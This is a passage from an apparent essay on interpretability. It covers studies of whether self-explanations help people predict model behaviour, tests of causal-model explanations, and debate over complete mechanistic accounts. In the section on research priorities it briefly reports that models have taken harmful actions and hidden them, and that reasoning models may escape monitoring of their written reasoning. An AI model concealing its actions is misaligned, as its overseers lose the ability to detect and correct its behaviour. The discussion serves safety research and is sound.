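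Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran such a test with 28 volunteers. The volunteers saw a yes/no question, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, together with GPT-4's answer. They then predicted GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question, first without and then with an explanation written by GPT-4. The researchers told them to predict the model's answer rather than give their own. The test used 50 original questions, each with seven follow-ups produced in different ways.

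Explanations only slightly improved the volunteers' accuracy in predicting the model, from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 100 predictions for each kind of follow-up, that is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, and the main text reports no significance test. Yet the volunteers became much more confident that they could predict the model, with average confidence rising from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

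The type of follow-up affected the volunteers' accuracy more than the explanation did. When the follow-up changed a word such as "all" to "some", accuracy was 82% without an explanation and 84% with one. When it reversed an assumption in the original question, accuracy was 36% without an explanation and 40% with one. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the volunteers had a mistaken idea of how GPT-4 would respond here, and the explanations did little to correct it.

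The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up. For example, one that mentioned programmes offering free school lunches helped a volunteer predict an answer about whether students were guaranteed lunch. But explanations could mislead. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which led a volunteer to expect the model to call police work dangerous. That inference was plausible, but it didn't determine the model's answer.

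GPT-4 wrote these explanations of its own answers, and they may not describe how it reached them. The result is therefore evidence about what people do with plausible explanations, not what they could do with accurate ones.

Other researchers replace the human participants with language models, which are much cheaper. Hong and Roth did this and found larger gains, averaging about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. These models could decline to guess, which may account for part of the gain. They are also a poor substitute for people, since their yes/no predictions agreed with the volunteers' only about 60% of the time.

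Another problem is that language models can sometimes predict a text classifier's outputs without an explanation of the classifier. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) balanced their test so that each classifier was right on half of the examples, and a predictor that always gave the true label would score 50%. On several datasets, language models given only the task and the names of the classes scored over 70%, because they tended to make the same mistakes as the classifier. Explanations usually added little to these scores.

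The content of the explanation sometimes made no difference to the score. For a classifier that sorted biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the "dentist" class with words such as "teeth" and "D.D.S.", an American dental degree. Another method described it with words such as "Professor" and "Faculty", which counted against the class. The average score was 71.2% with either description.

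Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" stopped the predictors from relying on what they already knew, but the best explanation was then one that revealed which class each label stood for. It contained nothing about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including this explanation as a control. They also recommend testing more examples that the classifier gets wrong, since these show whether someone can predict the classifier's output and not just the right answer.

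None of these studies used causal models validated by interchange interventions, and no known human study has done so. The evidence that such models help people is therefore indirect. Huang and colleagues showed that causal variables help predict whether a language model will answer correctly, but a computer made those predictions.

To test whether people had learned how the hand-built network works, a human study would also have to include questions about what happens when a researcher replaces a hidden variable. If all the questions were about changes to the input, readers of $M'$ could do just as well as readers of $M$, because the circuits have the same truth table.

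### Four explanations compared

The table compares what a reader could learn from four explanations that are each successful in some way.

| Explanation | Effects of changing the input | Effects of changing a hidden variable | Cause of a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| a complete table of responses to inputs | all of them | none | which inputs mattered, but not the steps |
| a small causal model that passes on held-out inputs | those the model represents | those the model represents | the main steps, if the map is simple |
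| a causal model with thousands of variables that passes | only with a computer | only with a computer | perhaps, for one decision at a time |
| a readable causal model that passes through a parasite feature | often correct | correct only for certain swaps | a false account |

With 100 possible values each for income, debts and instalment, the complete table for the loan network would have a million rows. It would fully meet the sensitivity definition but fit both loan networks equally well.

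Someone who knows a small causal model, such as the one for Alpaca's price comparisons, can say that Alpaca rejected a price because it was above the upper limit and would have accepted a lower one. They can also predict the effect of changing the result of one comparison. The model's IIA was 86%, so some of these predictions would be wrong, and hidden pathways might account for part of the score. Still, this kind of explanation comes closest to meeting both definitions, and success on new prompts is good evidence that it describes more than the training pairs.

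The usefulness of a causal model with thousands of variables depends partly on whether the reader may use a computer. A reader with a computer can answer any what-if question by running the causal model, but could also run the network itself, so every network would satisfy the sensitivity definition. Without a computer, answering these questions seems hopeless, since participants in Slack and colleagues' study did no better than chance on networks with three hidden nodes.

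The understanding definition is easier for the large model to meet in one respect, because it concerns the cause of a single decision, not of every decision. If only a dozen of the model's variables mattered to one refusal, a researcher could pick them out and present them to the applicant. Merging variables might also shrink the whole model, but a given network may not have a small causal model.

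The carry in two-digit addition shows what can go wrong when a readable causal model depends on a parasite feature. The carry model correctly predicts the results of ordinary sums and of swaps inside the learned subspace, but it wrongly implies that removing the subspace would cause errors in many of the sums that need a carry. The interchange test does not catch this mistake because it never removes the subspace.

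By the understanding definition, the carry model is worse than the complete table. Someone with only the table knows that the steps are missing, but someone who trusts the carry model has a clear and probably false idea of them. In Hong and Roth's study, a plausible explanation raised volunteers' confidence without improving their predictions.

### Whether complete accounts are a sensible goal

Researchers have become more divided over whether to try to explain whole networks. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also studies what models do at different levels of abstraction.

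Lindsey gives several practical reasons. Models have taken harmful actions and tried to conceal them, and investigators need to know what led to these decisions. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may no longer be enough to catch misbehaviour. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six others, describes moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress by experiment. Both teams had pursued the more ambitious goal before turning away from it, which is some evidence of how hard it is. Their decisions don't prove that complete accounts are impossible, since both teams were choosing what to work on when safety problems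 are urgent.

Cammarata is more optimistic in an essay he describes as a working hypothesis. He thinks researchers can already understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and can study networks directly without first untangling them. In an improved version of an older image classifier, he found 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

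Readable neurons would make causal models much easier to write, but they don't supply the causal structure. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) discusses an example from Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works. Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*. When researchers removed 18 neurons associated with the film, the model answered "Simba" and gave "Scar" a probability of 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91.

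This answers one what-if question about the inside of the network. It doesn't show whether removing four of the neurons would have been enough, whether four different ones would have had the same effect, or whether the neurons act separately or only in combination. In a much smaller Qwen model, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that groups of neurons could affect answers about capital cities and seemed to transfer between questions, but it reports no evidence that they held anything specific to the question.

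"Complete" also needs a definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given level of precision. At the highest precision, the complete account is the network itself, which researchers already have. At a lower precision, someone has to decide which errors are acceptable for the account's intended use.

They also point out that a complete account of a network could still leave out why the system that uses it acted as it did. Mechanistic explanations describe a model, such as the network that produces probabilities for the next token, but people mostly use systems, which may run the model many times, combine it with other models and let it use tools.

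The two definitions don't require a complete account. An investigator who wants to know why a model concealed an action needs the cause of that decision, and someone who monitors a model may only need to know which changes would make it misbehave. A partial causal model can be enough for either purpose if it includes the variables that matter. It is hard to know whether it does, so the investigator also has to test the activations the causal model leaves out.
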